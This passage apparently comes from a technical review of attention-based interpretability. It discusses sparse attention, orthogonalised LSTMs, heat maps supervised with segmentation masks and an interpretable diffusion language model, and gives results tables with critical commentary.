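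They also tested whether models whose attention falls off faster with distance are worse at retrieving facts, and concluded that they are not. Their main comparison is evidence against this conclusion. At 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 90 per cent in the smaller Llama model and by 82 per cent in OPT-1.3B, and the Llama model retrieved the right name less often, in 58.5 per cent of trials against 84 per cent for OPT. The better support for their conclusion is that both models retrieved names more often as the distance grew, even though attention to distant tokens is lower. But the gaps between competing facts also changed with distance, which makes this comparison hard to interpret too.

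Reducing attention has produced one clear effect. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) studied prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but models often answer no when X is false, apparently because they check whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it. In all ten models tested, the last token of the prompt attended more to the claim before wrong answers than before right ones, and the difference was statistically significant in nine.

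They then subtracted a constant from the attention scores between the answer and the claim. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this raised accuracy from 73.9 to 82.4 per cent. When the question was whether X is true, accuracy barely changed (80.7 to 79.6 per cent), so the model had not simply become more likely to answer yes. Attention to the claim therefore caused some of this model's errors.

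In Qwen 3.5 9B, however, accuracy rose by only one point, and the other eight models showed smaller, mixed or no effects. Nearly all the models had the same attention pattern, but changing it clearly helped only one. Telling the models not to check facts worked much better, raising accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent, averaged over ten models and four ways of expressing a belief.

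### Sparse attention

All the scores so far are applied to a trained model without changing it. Another approach is to restrict the model during training so that its attention is easier to trust. When many parameter settings fit the data equally well, some may have more faithful attention than others, and a restriction could lead training to those settings with little loss of accuracy. Fixing the first layer of the bracket networks made their attention patterns nearly identical across training runs, although consistent attention is not necessarily faithful.

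One restriction forces most attention weights to be exactly zero, so that a heatmap highlights only a few words. Softmax can't produce a zero, but a function called sparsemax can. It picks the set of non-negative weights summing to one that lies closest to the scores:

$$\text{sparsemax}(e)=\arg\min_{p}\ \lVert p-e\rVert^2.$$

In the three-word review, sparsemax replaces the weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with 0.845, 0.155 and 0, so "overlong" disappears from the heatmap.

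*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether sparse attention weights track importance better. They trained BiLSTMs and small two-layer Transformers on IMDB, SST and 20 Newsgroups. The table gives the average Kendall's tau between attention and importance on IMDB, first for the input words and then for the encoded vectors that the attention layer averages.

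| Network | Words, gradient | Words, leave-one-out | Vectors, gradient | Vectors, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.19 |

Sparse attention identifies the important vectors in the BiLSTM almost perfectly, partly because a vector with a weight of exactly zero can hardly affect the output. For words, the correlation mostly fell. Each vector still depended on many words, so a short list of vectors did not give a short list of words. Meister and colleagues suggest that a network pushed to be sparse may spread information differently among its vectors, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary could.

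They conclude that sparsity may make attention even less useful as an explanation. Their results on the other data sets are more mixed. On SST, the BiLSTM's correlation with gradients rose from 0.25 to 0.45. Across both networks, both measures and all three data sets, the correlation with word importance fell in seven cases and rose in five.

Their evidence is also unclear on whether importance itself becomes more concentrated as attention gets sparser. The correlations they list between sparsity and the spread of importance are negative, from −0.41 to −0.94, which would mean that it does, but they conclude the opposite. The safe reading is that sparsity in a pooling layer brings no reliable improvement. Its effect on accuracy is unknown, because they report accuracy only for the softmax networks (0.79 to 0.91).

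More recent work makes attention sparse in every layer of a Transformer. This should help more than a sparse pooling layer alone, which leaves the encoder free to mix the words beforehand. In a Transformer, information moves between positions only through self-attention, so if no chain of non-zero weights connects a token to the output, changing the token can't affect the output unless it also changes the attention pattern.

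*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) illustrates this with four-layer, single-head Transformers that add two-digit numbers. The ordinary and sparse networks both add correctly, but attention in the ordinary network is widely dispersed. In the sparse network, the first layer attends to the two digits that need adding, and the next layer attends to the carried digit only when there is one.

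*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, traces the method to a model of moving objects. Its training penalised the number of non-zero attention weights while keeping prediction quality at the level of an ordinary model. A later study adapted the technique to trained language models, which required another round of fine-tuning. In the addition example, the attention is readable and matches how people would do the sum. This is evidence of plausibility, but removal tests would still be needed to establish faithfulness.

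### More distinct hidden states

Meister and colleagues' results suggest that the encoder is the better place to intervene. Mohankumar and colleagues did so in two ways. One was the penalty for similar vectors, which improved agreement between attention and gradients on nearly every data set. The other, the Orthogonal LSTM, builds the restriction into the network. At each word it takes the new vector $\hat h_t$ and subtracts the part that points along the sum $\bar h_t$ of the earlier vectors:

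$$h_t=\hat h_t-\frac{\hat h_t\cdot\bar h_t}{\bar h_t\cdot\bar h_t}\,\bar h_t.$$

If the earlier vectors sum to (2, 0) and the new vector is (3, 1), the network keeps only (0, 1). This removes what the new position shares with the earlier ones, so the weight on that position now applies to something specific to it.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is a network that has no contextual encoder.

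| Data set | Ordinary LSTM | With penalty | Orthogonal | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 80.05 |
| IMDB | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.71 | 88.29 |
| Yelp | 95.60 | 95.40 | 96.00 | 92.85 |
| Amazon | 93.73 | 92.90 | 93.04 | 87.88 |
| Anemia | 88.54 | 90.09 | 90.17 | 88.27 |
| Diabetes | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 | 85.39 |

The penalty improves performance on Anemia and reduces it by less than two points on the other datasets. The Orthogonal LSTM, which applies a stricter rule, loses more than five points on Diabetes.

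On SST and IMDB, the restricted networks do about as well as a network that uses no context (last column), so they may have gained faithful attention mainly by giving up context. On Amazon, they beat that network by five points and still have much more distinct vectors than the ordinary LSTM, which is the best sign that a network can use context and keep its attention informative.

When Mohankumar and colleagues removed vectors in order of attention until the decision changed, the restricted networks' weights ranked the vectors more precisely than the ordinary network's. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), a survey, reports that the penalised network's rationales, the words that suffice for its prediction, were shorter and received more of the attention. In a comparison that concerned only plausibility, people preferred its heatmaps to the ordinary network's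 in 62 per cent of cases for sentence inference and 99 per cent for simple questions about a story.

### Heat maps trained on image masks

Researchers can also supervise the heat map directly. In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) train image classifiers with segmentation masks, which mark the pixels that belong to the object. They call the heat map "attention", but they compute it with Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by their gradients. Their results therefore apply to attention weights only by analogy.

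If $\alpha$ is the average heat inside the mask and $\beta$ the average outside it, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}}+\lambda(\beta-\alpha),$$

with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the second term. For a map with average heat of 0.6 on the dog and 0.1 on the background, the second term is $-0.5\lambda$. For a map of equal heat everywhere it is zero.

Hundal and colleagues tried this on six kinds of network and three data sets, covering breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers. A network trained with supervised explanations may learn to produce a convincing map while basing its decision on something else. To check for this, they blacked out pixels in order from the highest score on the map to the lowest and measured the network's confidence. The area under the confidence curve was 39 per cent lower than for networks whose training maps came from CLIP, a pretrained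 model that links images and text. When they started from a black image and restored the highest-scoring pixels first, the area was 35.3 per cent higher.

The second test matters because a merely fragile network would lose confidence quickly in the first test but would not regain it faster in the second. The supervision seems to have changed what the networks rely on as well as what their maps show.

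Accuracy was higher with supervision than without it in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and data set, though not always significantly. The largest drop was from 86.6 to 84.0 per cent, for a Vision Transformer on pets. The method adds no computation when the network is run, but someone has to supply a mask for every training image. It also assumes that the right evidence is known in advance, which is reasonable for a picture of a dog but much less so for a legal judgment or a chain of reasoning.

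### A language model trained for attribution

Removal tests create inputs that are unfamiliar to the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by changing how the model learns. Its model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which learns by reconstructing tokens hidden at random by a special mask, and the share of hidden tokens varies from none to all. The model therefore learns to represent a position about which it has no information, so masking a word to measure its importance gives it a familiar kind of input.

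The model also has a module between the Transformer and the output step that expresses each output score as an exact sum of contributions. Some contributions come from a library of more than 33,000 human-readable concepts, and the rest come from a part that accounts for whatever the library leaves out. The module holds 4 per cent of the parameters. The model is designed to let users trace an output to input tokens, concepts and training data.

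Madsen and colleagues trained versions with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module worsened performance slightly, and this effect did not grow with scale. The full model came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of comparable open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison can't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, because the models also differ in training budget and method. The comparison with and without the module is better evidence that the effect is small.

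Their measures of interpretability improved with scale, but these are about concepts, for example how accurately the model predicts them and how much of the output passes through them. None of these measures tests whether the scores for input tokens match the effects of masking those tokens. Steerling-8B has the usual attention layers, but its designers built a separate route for explaining its outputs instead of relying on attention weights.
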